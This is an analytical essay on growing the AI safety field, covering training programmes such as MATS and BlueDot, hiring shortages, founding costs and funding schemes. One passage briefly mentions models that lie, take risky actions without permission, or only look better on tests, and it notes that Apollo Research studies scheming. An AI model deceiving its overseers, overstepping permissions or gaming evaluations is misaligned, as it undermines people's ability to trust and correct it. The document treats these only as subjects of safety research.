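Fast growth can lower a field's standards because newcomers have less time to learn what older members know and pass it on. An influential 2022 memo argued against building a mass movement for AI safety because it would reduce the field's quality. Kidd pointed out that frontier companies had since doubled or tripled in size each year, apparently without worrying about a drop in quality. The commenter who wanted cautious founders replied that companies can choose staff more easily because they don't need all of them to care about the mission.

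Companies also find out sooner when standards slip, because customers stop paying. Another commenter observed that safety nonprofits get most of their feedback from funders, AI companies and peers. A group can therefore spend years on an easy problem that looks like alignment research, especially if a large funder likes it. This danger is greatest for research groups whose success is hard to measure, and smaller for groups with a well-defined job, such as checking whether a model can carry out a known type of cyberattack.

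Duplication is a more ordinary harm. One of Kidd's readers advised against starting the fifth evaluations company or the fourth interpretability lab when METR and Goodfire already exist. Some repetition is useful, but every organisation needs its own director, accounts and fundraising. Suppose the field has 20 senior researchers to spare. Two organisations would need two of them as directors, while ten would need half of them, and junior researchers would lose much of their supervision. This makes small groups that extend someone else's agenda the hardest to justify.

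### Lending developers credibility

A safety organisation can also make a developer look more responsible than it is. Hoffman (2017) made this complaint about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. By his count, the grant was larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else for the board seat, and that the obvious candidate was recognition as a safety venture.

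Hoffman's argument is a problem for people who defend the grant by saying that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. If the money mattered less, more of the grant's effect must have come from Karnofsky's work on the board and from the endorsement. The forum participant who had talked to Karnofsky said that Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the leadership's agenda, but that it is hard to show what a single board member changes.

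New evaluators face the same problem on a smaller scale. A developer can advertise that outsiders tested its model even if they had only two days and no access to its internal records. A young organisation that needs its first client may accept those terms. It can limit the damage by publishing what it could not check, as METR did after the Hugging Face incident, and by refusing to let the client describe a brief test as an audit.

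Research that makes a developer's products both safer and easier to sell is harder to judge. A commenter under Kidd's post worried that new founders would end up selling training environments with only a vague connection to safety. Another thought that even these would help on balance if they taught models to lie less and to stop taking risky actions without permission, because people could then rely on the models for safety research. That seems right if someone checks that the models really behave better, since the developer may only have taught them to look better on tests.

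### Putting new teams under established bodies

One of Hobbhahn's readers proposed in 2023 that new teams should operate under established organisations instead of independently. The reader argued that more independent organisations would mean more leaks of dangerous information, more accidental capabilities research and more conflict between groups. Under the proposal, a new team would answer fully to the parent organisation's leaders, both legally and in practice, and would see only some of the parent's sensitive information.

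Placing new teams under a parent organisation would partly address the unilateralist's curse, because fewer people would decide what to publish. It would also save administrative work and might let a senior researcher supervise several teams. But it would do little to prevent the most serious cases of capability spillover. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic chose to build frontier models, and a team under them would have had to go along with that choice. Epoch's researchers left an existing organisation to start Mechanize, and a parent organisation couldn't have stopped them from leaving.

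Fully subordinating new groups to a parent organisation also gives up their freedom to pursue unusual plans, which is much of the reason to start new organisations. If the parent is wrong about a risk, all its teams may repeat the mistake. The parent would also have to find managers for the newcomers despite the shortage.

Another reader liked the idea of more structure but preferred common standards, like those for engineering or financial reporting. This reader wanted independent researchers to keep trying different projects until the field knew what those standards should be.

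A looser arrangement would keep most of the benefit. A new team could choose its own research and staff while an established organisation handled its accounts and had the right to delay publication of dangerous findings. Teams that test for biological or cyber risks have the strongest reason to accept such delays, provided the organisation that can impose them isn't the developer whose model they are testing.

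## How people enter the field

Many people who work at safety organisations entered the field through a training programme, and most of these programmes started after 2020. A newcomer typically takes an introductory course, learns any technical skills they lack, does a research project under a mentor, and then looks for a job, a grant or a place on a doctoral programme. An experienced engineer may skip the courses, and some people do two or three mentored projects before they are hired.

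### From a first course to a mentored project

BlueDot Impact runs the best-known introductory courses. Each takes 25 to 40 hours, in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. Most people begin with a course on where AI is heading and what would make it go well, then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity. People who want to switch careers can apply for a grant. BlueDot Impact started in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge and says it has trained more than 10,000 people. It plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year.

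BlueDot's courses have been easier to get into than to finish. BlueDot offered places to 342 of its 450 applicants in 2022. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that only half the participants in the June 2024 course completed a project.

People who need more engineering practice can take ARENA, a full-time course of about five weeks in London that teaches programmers the machine-learning skills for safety experiments. ML4Good runs nine-day camps for about 20 people, with four in Britain and France in September and October 2026. Participants pay their own travel costs, though some can get help. ML4Good looks for people who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course.

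The next step is a project with a mentor. SPAR is remote and part-time, so participants can keep a job or continue a degree. LASR Labs brings people to London for about three months. AI developers also run fellowships, which can be very hard to get into. Ryan Kidd of MATS, speaking from memory in a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, thought Anthropic's accepted about 2% of applicants. For policy research, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs a full-time, three-month fellowship in London and Washington. According to GovAI, a record 74 people took part in 2025.

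MATS, the largest of the research fellowships, started running three cohorts a year in 2026. The next begins in January 2027 and lasts 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London. MATS pays fellows $6,400 a month, covers their housing, meals and travel, and provides a computing budget of up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 in technical subjects. Afterwards, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. About 80% of recent applicants got one, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page.

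### How MATS chooses mentors and fellows

MATS chooses its mentors first. Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that 275 people applied to be mentors in summer 2026 and 30 advisers reviewed them. MATS accepted roughly the top tenth outright and rejected the bottom 40%. To choose among the rest, it considered how fellows and staff had rated returning mentors, and it kept some places for unusual research agendas.

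Kidd modelled the panel of advisers on the experts whom Coefficient Giving consulted about its grants. This helped MATS raise money, and he says the funder now trusts MATS to choose mentors without it. But the same circle of experts may then influence which agendas get grants and which get trainees. MATS reduces this problem by offering places for unusual agendas, though it also decides which ideas count as promising long shots.

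Applicants for MATS fellowships fill in a general application and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who want to do experimental research may also have to take a research judgement test and a programming test that lasts three to five hours. Successful applicants then apply to particular mentors, who can set interviews or trial tasks. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for example, asks for ten hours of research on an interpretability problem. MATS then matches fellows with mentors based on how they rank each other.

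The most detailed figures on this process come from an unsigned analysis of MATS data (2026). The analysis isn't on MATS's website and looks partly machine-written. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. A language model screened them and scored their materials, and about 600 went on to the mentors, who chose about 120. That last figure matches MATS's *Summer 2026* page, which announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, but the analysis's finer results need more caution.

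Its most interesting finding is that applications predict performance poorly. In the three cohorts it examined, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on a commercial programming test helped people get in but barely correlated with those ratings. The test may still be useful, because MATS only sees how the people it admitted perform, and most of them scored well. A test can separate good programmers from bad ones without helping much to predict which of 100 good programmers will be the best researcher.

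MATS has become much more selective, partly because its applicant pool has grown. Kidd wrote in a comment under his 2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders* that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, a chapter of the unsigned analysis, counts 1,454 completed applications in summer 2025 and 2,210 a year later.

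People disagree about whether the fellows have improved. A commenter under Kidd's post thought that the typical fellow had got worse with each recent cohort, and that half of them couldn't explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd disagreed, saying that mentors' ratings, job placements and programming scores had consistently risen. The unsigned analysis puts the average rating between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of four cohorts, which supports neither view. Kidd and the commenter may also value different things. Kidd accepts that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on reading about AI strategy, and he thinks this is an improvement.

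### What becomes of 1,000 applicants

The following example combines the summer 2026 intake with the careers of earlier fellows. Every figure below the first row is an estimate.

| Stage | People | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Apply to MATS | 1,000 | Starting point |
| Reach the mentors | about 270 | 600 of 2,200 applicants in summer 2026 |
| Receive an offer | about 55 | 120 of 2,200 applicants |
| Later work on AI safety | about 41 | 75% of MATS's pre-2026 alumni |
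| Of these, work for independent bodies | about 31 | Assumes three-quarters |
| Of these, work for frontier developers | about 10 | Assumes one-quarter |

The figure of 41 depends on everyone accepting the offer and on the 2026 fellows doing as well as their predecessors. The 75% is MATS's own figure and covers work in "alignment, transparency, and security", a fairly broad category.

The last two rows are little better than guesses. MATS says more than 200 alumni work at a list of employers that mixes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with UK AISI, Redwood Research and METR. A 2025 alumni survey, reported in another chapter of the unsigned analysis, doesn't help either. Its categories overlap so much that in one cohort all four respondents appear to work for both a safety organisation and a frontier developer. The table therefore uses the share for the whole field, based on McAleese's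 count and Glass.ai's figures for the developers. If half the alumni went to developers instead, each side would get about 20.

Hobbhahn's benchmark is for at least half of MATS participants to get jobs immediately. If he meant after the first three months, MATS probably still doesn't meet it. Kidd says that about 75% of fellows go on to an extension, so at most a quarter can start a job elsewhere straight away. The extension is useful, though, because it gives fellows time to finish a paper and show employers what they can do. MATS does better on the looser measure of whether participants eventually work in the field, since well over half do.

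An older survey gives a similar but less reliable result. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which had ended between several months and two years earlier. Of the 72 who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment and another 29% did alignment research independently. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the true share with a job or internship could be anywhere from 22%, if none of the others had one, to 77%, if they all did. The extremes are unlikely, but people with good news are usually more willing to answer a survey, so 49% may be too high.

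In a fundraising appeal for MATS's 2026 programmes, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. This is probably too low now. The stipend and the smaller of the two computing budgets come to $43,200 for 12 weeks, before housing or food, though most fellows have spent far less on computing than MATS allowed. At the older figure, MATS spends about $54,000 for each alumnus who works on AI safety. Many of these alumni might have entered the field without MATS, so the cost of each researcher it adds to the field may be higher.

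### Whether the programmes cause the careers

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) examined 17 programmes, including BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR, LASR Labs, MATS and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who didn't take part. Without one, a high placement rate may only mean that a programme selected people who would have succeeded anyway.

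MATS's figures are especially hard to interpret because, as Kidd told Haimes, it deliberately picks the strongest applicants rather than those it could help the most. This is reasonable, because the strongest will soon be able to lead research and supervise others. But a programme that chose weaker applicants and helped them more could have a greater effect despite a lower placement rate.

The most useful follow-up is BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment course impact*. BlueDot checked what all 342 people it had offered a place were doing, using their online profiles and a survey in January 2024. It judged from their applications that 18 had been working on AI safety before the course. Two years later 123 were, an increase of 105. But 85 of the 105 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. BlueDot believes that the course sped up the careers of those 85,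 and that most of the other 20 would not be working on AI safety without it.

This is better evidence than a survey alone, because BlueDot also counted people who never replied. The estimate of 20 could still be wrong in either direction. Some people with no earlier interest in AI safety might have found it anyway when ChatGPT came out later in 2022, and some of the 85 might have given up without the course. BlueDot could have learned more by tracing the 108 people it turned away. It did look up a few rejected applicants to a later course, and concluded in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that it should probably have accepted them, given what they were doing by then, which suggests that some people do well without the course.

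Even with this uncertainty, the 2022 course looks cheap. It cost about £440 per student, or £150,000 in all. That is £7,500 per career if 20 people owe their careers to it, and £30,000 if only five do. But these people may have needed other training later, and each programme they attended could count the same career as its own success.

If MATS, like BlueDot, was decisive for about one in five of its alumni in the field, the cost per additional person would rise from $54,000 to about $270,000. The true fraction may well be lower, since MATS applicants are usually more committed to the field than people taking a first course.

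Kidd answers that MATS mainly aims to help people enter the field sooner. In his comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he says that a realistic alternative to MATS is for junior researchers to get a grant, move to a city where safety researchers work and hope that a mentor answers their emails, which could easily waste half a year. If MATS brings 41 people into the field six months earlier, the gain is about 20 years of work, which is valuable, especially if little time is left, but much less than 41 careers.

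Alumni's accounts suggest that MATS speeds up some people's work and has larger effects on others. In the 2024 survey, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. In 2025, 32 alumni credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from a mentor. Part of MATS's value is probably in helping employers recruit, since a stronger CV and a reference help them find good people but don't make a candidate a better researcher.

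A lottery among equally promising applicants would give a clearer answer. Suppose MATS had 120 places, found 240 applicants who were good enough, and drew lots. If 75% of the winners and 60% of the losers later worked on AI safety, the difference would be 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about six, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. One cohort would be too small to detect a difference of five points, but MATS could combine several.

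Kidd questions whether the results of a lottery would be worth having, since they would take 6 to 18 months. A lottery would also give mentors some fellows they hadn't ranked highest, and those mentors might stop volunteering. MATS could avoid both problems by comparing the applicants it barely accepted in earlier rounds with those it barely rejected. That would show the programme's effect on borderline applicants, though probably not on the few exceptional fellows who go on to found organisations. Applications predict performance so poorly that many borderline decisions must already be close to random, which makes the comparison fairer.

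Neither method would detect displacement. If an organisation has ten vacancies and MATS fellows take five of them, five other applicants miss out. The field then gains only if the fellows are better than the people they displaced, or if the organisation creates extra posts for them. If jobs are the main limit, new employers will grow the field more than another fellowship would. If employers would hire more people but can't find good enough ones, training alone can increase the number of researchers.

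### Many juniors, few managers

Employers mostly describe the second situation. In 2024 Kidd and his colleagues published findings from interviews with 31 leaders and hiring managers at technical safety teams, and sorted researchers into three types. "Connectors" turn theoretical arguments into new research agendas, "iterators" develop an agenda through experiments, and "amplifiers" manage people and projects but know enough to follow the research. Most teams wanted iterators. Teams of 10 to 30 people most wanted amplifiers, because few people combine research experience with a talent for management. Hardly anyone advertised for connectors, who usually lead their own organisations.

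By January 2026, Kidd expected amplifiers to become the most sought-after type within a year or two. AI agents were making it easier to code experiments, so a team could run more projects and needed more people to direct them. Employers had also told MATS that they had money and vacancies but couldn't find applicants who met their standards. Fast-growing teams are reluctant to hire anyone who won't soon be able to supervise others. Kidd believed one manager at Anthropic had 18 people reporting to them.

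Teichman's interviews suggest the same. Coefficient Giving says that a lack of staff time is what mainly limits what it can achieve, and that it especially wants experienced people who can set strategy and build programmes.

The surplus of junior applicants will probably grow. Hobbhahn already saw a large one in 2023. Kidd estimates that the field grows by about 25% a year and applications to MATS by 40% to 70%. If applications grow by 50% a year and jobs by 25%, the number of applicants per job doubles in less than four years. Rejected applicants also have fewer alternatives than people rejected by Google, because the field is so small. Kidd suggests a doctorate in computer science or a job at an ordinary technology company, but admits that this is deeply unsatisfying for people who think time is short.

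The main programmes mostly train the kind of people employers already have plenty of. The median MATS fellow is 27, and Kidd says that 20% have no bachelor's degree yet and 15% have a doctorate. Someone who has managed 30 people for a decade is unlikely to leave that job to spend three months as a trainee on $6,400 a month, and may need only a short introduction to the subject and a job offer. MATS has started a track for founders and field-builders, and has considered a residency of one to two years for senior researchers.

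Senior operations posts in the field are also hard to fill, even though MATS hires only about 2% of the people who apply for its own operations jobs. Kidd thinks many jobs in finance, law, marketing and human resources don't require specialist knowledge of AI safety or much devotion to the cause. If he is right, organisations could ease part of the shortage by recruiting experienced people from ordinary companies and charities.

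The evidence for a shortage of policy and security specialists is weaker. MATS has separate tracks for both and asks for applicants with backgrounds in national security, cybersecurity and US-China relations. That shows what MATS thinks employers need, but not how many vacancies they have. These specialists are probably hard to train from scratch. A graduate can learn to run experiments on a language model in a few months, but it takes years to learn how a ministry makes decisions or how to defend a data centre against a foreign intelligence service.

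### What developers and nonprofits pay

Experienced people also have well-paid alternatives. In January 2026, Kidd estimated that a junior software engineer at a frontier developer could expect about $350,000 a year. He guessed that people at mid-level and above made more than $1 million, even on safety teams, but said he had no private data on this. So people don't seem to give up pay by working on safety at a developer, though they usually do by working for a nonprofit.

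Pay varies widely among nonprofits. Kidd believed that METR paid more than $300,000 for most jobs, while research scientists at FAR AI, a technical safety nonprofit, got about $100,000 to $170,000. MATS pays its staff much less than METR does. Even METR can't offer shares, which at a developer can be worth more than the salary if the company's value keeps rising.

Coefficient Giving now encourages the organisations it supports to budget for higher salaries. This helps if it attracts people from AI developers or other industries, but if nonprofits merely outbid each other for the same few managers, the field pays more for the same work. Higher salaries also limit how many people an organisation can hire. A salary budget of $3 million pays for 20 people at $150,000 or ten at $300,000. Employers say they have plenty of junior applicants and too few senior ones, so raising senior salaries makes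 more sense than raising everyone's.

Nonprofits probably lose staff to developers because of pay, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal, and nobody has published turnover figures showing how often it happens. One former member of MATS's team now manages Anthropic's outside partnerships on AI safety, and Kahn reported that AI companies hire away people with the skills to audit them. These people may also have moved for access to better models or more computing power. Some people leave developers for nonprofits despite the pay cut, as Brundage did when he left OpenAI and founded AVERI.

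### Visas and shared offices

Location matters almost as much as pay. Kidd advises anyone in the United States who wants a technical safety job to move to the San Francisco Bay Area. People in its shared offices, such as Constellation in Berkeley, hear unpublished opinions and plans, and get to know researchers who might recommend them. He points out that if he met all 300 participants in a remote programme, each would gain one contact, whereas each could meet hundreds of people by coming to the Bay Area.

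Moving doesn't guarantee a job, however. Kidd remembers that many people moved to the Bay Area in the summer of 2022, when money was plentiful, and that very few of them found work.

Many people can't move at all. Foreigners need a visa for the United States, and MATS covers the cost of a J-1, a visa for temporary exchange visitors. For summer 2026, fellows who couldn't get a visa could go to London instead, according to *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a programme listing. But a J-1 doesn't let its holder take a permanent American job afterwards, so a foreign fellow may need a new visa just as an employer becomes interested. MATS also accepts a few exceptional people remotely. Others could more cheaply spend three months at a programme in Berkeley or London and take their new contacts home, as Kidd suggests.

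*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues that people such as a manager with children at school and a partner who has a job would find it easier to change careers if more cities had a shared office for AI safety. New organisations could start there, alongside independent researchers and remote staff of organisations elsewhere. The essay lists Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal as cities with many technology workers and no such office. It adds that a field concentrated in a few places is prone to groupthink, and that people in Britain and the Bay Area already have usefully different priorities.

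The argument about mid-career people is more convincing, because employers say they lack such people. An office in Seattle could reach engineers and managers who have worked at large technology companies for years and would never apply for a fellowship in Berkeley. But the office would only be useful if somebody will employ them in Seattle. Existing organisations would have to accept more remote staff, or local founders would have to start new organisations.

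The essay also gives four objections to its own proposal. Offices are expensive, though money is less scarce than it was. The people who could run one well have other important things to do. A new office has few users until a local community exists, and a community is slow to form without an office. An office may also draw people away from Berkeley, London or Washington, where they would have achieved more.

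The last objection applies mainly to people who would otherwise have moved, such as a 23-year-old who might have found a mentor in Berkeley but settles for Denver. A 45-year-old who was never going to leave Denver loses nothing. Funders could limit the other risks by first renting a few desks in a city where several safety organisations already have remote staff, and looking for a full-time director only when the desks are full.

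## How a new organisation is founded

Training programmes produce researchers, but somebody has to found and run the organisations that employ them. In November 2025, Ryan Kidd of MATS argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives the people who do this too little status and support. He says researchers get more respect, better access to the offices where grantmakers spend time, and often more pay. Podcasts and career guides hold up researchers as examples and give less attention to people who build organisations. Some grantmakers have also deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations.

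Kidd has in mind a field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would require growth of 33% to 78% a year. At the 25% a year he estimates for research staff today, the field would grow about sixfold in that time. He says he has a stake in the question because he founds organisations and trains people for them. He also calls his post "hot takes" and admits that it has less evidence than he would like.

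He lists successful founders who do a lot of research themselves, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Beth Barnes of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, and takes this as a sign that the field rewards research more than building. A critic in the comments thought research was part of why such people succeed. The critic said the best organisations came from founders who wrote a lot and developed a clear view of the problem as they went, but that even this didn't predict success very well. A safety nonprofit has no sales to learn from, so its leader has to be able to judge whether the work is useful.

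The critic wanted future founders to publish their thinking first, or to spend a long time under someone who had. Kidd agreed that they should test their ideas on other people, but thought a written pitch could be enough unless they were founding a research organisation, in which case they should often be leading papers. That distinction seems sensible, because judging people matters more than judging theories of alignment for someone who runs an office or an introductory course. The critic would demand more even of those founders, and thinks MATS's biggest weakness is that almost nobody on its staff does research.

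### From a trial team to a working organisation

A new organisation usually starts as a trial team of two to five people who work on the idea together before they commit to it. They need to find out whether they get on, and whether somebody else is already doing the same thing. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* strongly recommends talking to anyone who might be doing similar work, since founders may decide that their plan would work better as a new team in an existing organisation. Apollo Research started in 2023 with eight people, a number it called unusually large but expected to work because many of them had worked together before and all of them agreed on a research agenda.

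The team then needs a way to receive money. Registering a charity can be slow. Luthien (2026), a start-up that makes safety products for AI coding agents, was still waiting for the American tax authority to rule on its charitable status when it decided to become a company instead. A new team can avoid this delay by using a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that can accept grants and handle administration for it. Apollo's sponsor was the research charity Rethink Priorities. Apollo planned to leave after 6 to 12 months but stayed until January 2026, more than two and a half years after its launch.

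Once they have a sponsor, the founders can look for a seed grant. Coefficient Giving makes its smallest founding grants to people who have no legal entity. For larger grants, it expects applicants to have an entity, be ready to set one up quickly, or use a sponsor.

Founders choose between a charity and a company, appoint a board, and make sure the organisation owns what they invent. Changing the legal form later takes work. When Apollo became a company, it had to hire a valuation firm and buy its intellectual property from the nonprofit at the assessed price. Luthien's founders avoided this by assigning their work directly to the company when they incorporated it.

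A new organisation's first hires depend more on money than on applicants. Apollo grew from 7 to 15 full-time equivalents in about eight months, and new staff could usually contribute within a week or two. But Apollo Research (2024) says that fundraising took its leaders away from research far more than they had expected, and that some excellent candidates went to industry because Apollo couldn't make them firm offers fast enough. Apollo's early popularity also made fundraising harder, because several funders assumed someone else was covering the whole gap, according to *Apollo Research*, its appeal for donations on Manifund. The appeal adds that experienced people are often reluctant to join an organisation with only a few months' money.

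The last step, access to models and computing power, can take years. A new team can begin with models that anyone can use. Apollo Research also gained OpenAI's trust over time, which few founders can count on doing with a developer. In its first year, it tested an OpenAI service for customising models before the service was released, and built tests of deception under contract to the UK AI Security Institute. In 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*. By 2026 it had run a pilot in which six evaluators spent four months examining training, evaluations and internal use at OpenAI.

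### What the first year costs

In 2023 Hobbhahn suggested a "starter package" of $250,000 to $500,000 to support five people for six months. That is $50,000 to $100,000 per person for six months, or $500,000 to $1 million for the whole team for a year.

A budget from Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research hackathons and fellowships, falls near the bottom of that range. *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* reports that the organisation wanted $954,800 to employ the equivalent of eight people for 12 months. The table scales this down to five people and compares it with the budget of a technical team that pays competitive salaries in 2026.

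| | Apart's budget, scaled to five people | Technical team of five in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $432,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Computing, software and travel | $97,500 | $500,000 |
| Fiscal sponsor and other indirect costs | $67,250 | $190,000 |
| Total | about $597,000 | about $1,690,000 |

The right-hand column assumes that each person costs $200,000, which is between the salaries Kidd believes FAR AI and METR pay. It also assumes that each person gets $8,000 a month for computing, the lower of MATS's two allowances, and that indirect costs are the same proportion of other spending as at Apart. On these assumptions, a technical team needs 1.7 to 3.4 times as much money as Hobbhahn suggested. A policy team that uses hardly any computing power could manage on about $1.15 million.

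A founder should also raise more than the year's spending. Apollo tries to always keep at least six months' funding in reserve, so a team with a six-month starter package would be at that minimum on its first day. To end its first year with the same reserve, the technical team in the table would need about $2.5 million.

### Incubators and small grants

Grantmakers tend to fund people they know or have heard good things about, so a capable stranger may struggle to raise even a small amount. Kidd thinks MATS would have found it hard to expand if he hadn't made the right connections at a workshop in the winter of 2021–22. Incubators offer founders such introductions, along with advice and sometimes money.

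The incubator Catalyze Impact ran a pilot programme in London for eleven new organisations in the winter of 2024–25. Founders could come from any country and set up either a charity or a company. By the time Catalyze presented the organisations publicly, some had received their first funding through its network of seed funders. Seldon Lab, in San Francisco, accepts only for-profit companies. Kidd credits another incubator, Halcyon Futures, with helping to launch Goodfire, AVERI and several others, though some of those founders might have succeeded without it. AISafety.com, a directory of the field, has a page for founders.

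Start-ups can sell a small stake instead of asking for a grant. The *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* invests $100,000 and offers weekly office hours with Geoff Ralston, one of AVERI's donors. Under its "simple agreement for future equity", the fund gets no shares until a later investor sets a price, and its $100,000 then converts into shares at a company valuation of no more than $10 million. If the new investor values the company at $40 million, the fund gets roughly 1% of it instead of 0.25%. The five-person technical team in the table would spend $100,000 in about three weeks, so the offer suits two founders on low pay better than a group with employees.

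*We're building grantmaking.ai* describes many smaller projects that fall below the big funders' thresholds or outside their networks, and applicants who fill in similar forms for five different funders. The site it announces is a public database of funding opportunities. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* advertised the site's $1 million round of grants, each between $5,000 and $50,000.

### Project Tailwind

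Kidd wanted large funders to issue calls specifically for new organisations, with examples of what they would like to see. Ten months later Coefficient Giving did this with Project Tailwind. Its *About Project Tailwind* calls the people it is looking for "philanthropic founders", entrepreneurs who want to provide something that markets won't. Coefficient Giving is also employing talent scouts, paying a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder, approaching people directly, and holding pitch days and workshops with other organisations.

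An applicant first submits a short expression of interest. Coefficient Giving invites promising applicants to send a proposal describing their record and plans, and the strongest then have a short pitch meeting with its staff. Some are invited to a meeting without sending a proposal. Coefficient Giving aims to decide quickly after the meeting. It says it won't reply to everyone, and it automatically rejects submissions that its software identifies as AI-generated.

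Grants come in three sizes. Pre-seed grants of $200,000 to $2 million pay for 9 to 18 months of testing an idea and building a team. Seed grants of $2 million to $20 million cover 18 to 36 months. Organisations with a strong record, or new ones with exceptional founders, can ask for $20 million to more than $200 million. A team that is doing well can apply for the next size after three months.

Coefficient Giving's criteria are broad. It wants ambitious people who move fast, put impact first and can build a team, and the useful backgrounds it lists range from security-critical engineering to running events. But it requires the project to directly address catastrophic risks from AI, and the founder to be able to explain how it would reduce them. It also tells people not to apply unless they are ready to spend years on the work.

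Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published any results from Tailwind yet, which is unsurprising so soon after its launch in September 2026. The $160 million grant to Resolution was made before Tailwind launched, so it can't be counted among Tailwind's successes.

The funder's reason for seeking out founders goes back to late 2025, when the head of its AI governance team was trying to hire a recruiter. Coefficient Giving said then that most of the activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI had no significant project behind them, mainly because it and other funders received no promising applications to do them. Its examples included:

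- policy work in important countries that the field has neglected;
- software that would detect and block attempts to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- tools for spotting dangerous AI behaviour outside the laboratory;
- systems for recording and reporting AI incidents;
- technology for checking whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty.

The list may explain part of the shortage. Much of it requires security or policy specialists, who mostly work in other fields and may never have heard of Coefficient Giving. They are unlikely to apply unless someone seeks them out.

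Coefficient Giving sometimes decides what organisation should exist, finds a suitable founder and persuades that person to accept funding. It says this has worked very well, without giving figures, but that it takes much more staff time than assessing applications. A founder recruited this way may also find it hard to disagree with the funder later. Coefficient Giving tries to limit this by reshaping the project around the founder's strengths and views.

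### Apollo Research since 2023

Apollo mainly studies whether AI systems might scheme, meaning secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It has published enough about itself to show how an organisation changes after its founding.

| | Legal form | Staff | Sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Project under a fiscal sponsor | 8 | Starter grants, with $1.4 million still to find for the first year |
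| May 2024 | Project under a fiscal sponsor | 15 | Seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts |
| 2026 | Public benefit corporation | About 35 | Investors, with some continuing philanthropy |

The latest staff figure comes from an Apollo Research job advertisement and covers London and the rest of Europe. In May, three more people worked in a new San Francisco office, which Apollo hoped to expand to at least ten by the end of the year (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). Apollo's staff has thus more than quadrupled in three years, growing by over 60% a year, about three times as fast as McAleese's estimate for technical safety staff as a whole. Apollo's announcements don't include its total income or the size of its investment round.

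Apollo's report on its first year also lists several mistakes. It kept its interpretability research private for six months for fear of helping developers make AI more powerful, and found that the lack of outside feedback did more harm than it had expected. It waited most of a year before appointing official advisers. It also tried to build a whole new interpretability method in about nine months, which made it hard to tell which parts worked. A funder that encourages founders to be more ambitious should take this last mistake seriously, though Apollo still thinks ambitious projects are right if the team scales them back sooner when they go badly.

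Apollo's biggest change was becoming a public benefit corporation in January 2026. Rozenshtein and Brundage explain that directors of such a company have to balance its owners' financial interests against a public purpose. In 2023 Apollo had said that money from donors or governments would be best, and that trying to maximise profits from audits would create "obvious perverse incentives". Apollo Research (2026) says it made the change because it expects market demand for its evaluations to keep growing and doubts that a nonprofit could meet that demand at scale.

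To protect its purpose, Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Apollo will add a second such seat if the board grows to six. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been one of Apollo's official advisers since 2024. He can question decisions, but the other two directors can outvote him, and Apollo mentions no veto.

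Apollo took reasonable care with its donors. It had told them since 2023 that it might become a company, and it says the nonprofit will spend its remaining money in line with its mission. But donations also paid for the reputation and contacts Apollo built over two and a half years, which are hard to price. Donors who expect a successful nonprofit to become a company could agree with it at the start on what they should get back if it does.

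### Resolution and Sampura Research

Resolution started on a different scale, with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, its only funder at first. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, founded it with colleagues from the institute and from Timaeus, and first called it Sequent. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation.

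The condition is a good idea for a grant this large, because nobody can be sure that enough suitable people will join. Resolution aims for the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It will pay well above nonprofit rates but won't match the shares that developers offer.

For the same $160 million, a funder could have funded 320 to 640 of Hobbhahn's starter packages. Resolution gives several reasons for building one large organisation instead. It wants to use AI systems to do much of the research, which takes a lot of computing power and good engineers. Developers may not share their most advanced models with an outside group unless it has strong security, and one organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects. Resolution also expects ideas from different branches of theory to fill gaps in each other. If superintelligence arrived within a few years, separate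 groups that exchange ideas every six months would have few chances to combine them.

The argument about security is the strongest, because a five-person team can't pay for the security defences that a frontier developer has. The argument about ideas depends on whether people in one organisation keep pursuing different approaches. Resolution plans to give its research directors substantial control over their topics, culture and hiring, but they will all report to Irving.

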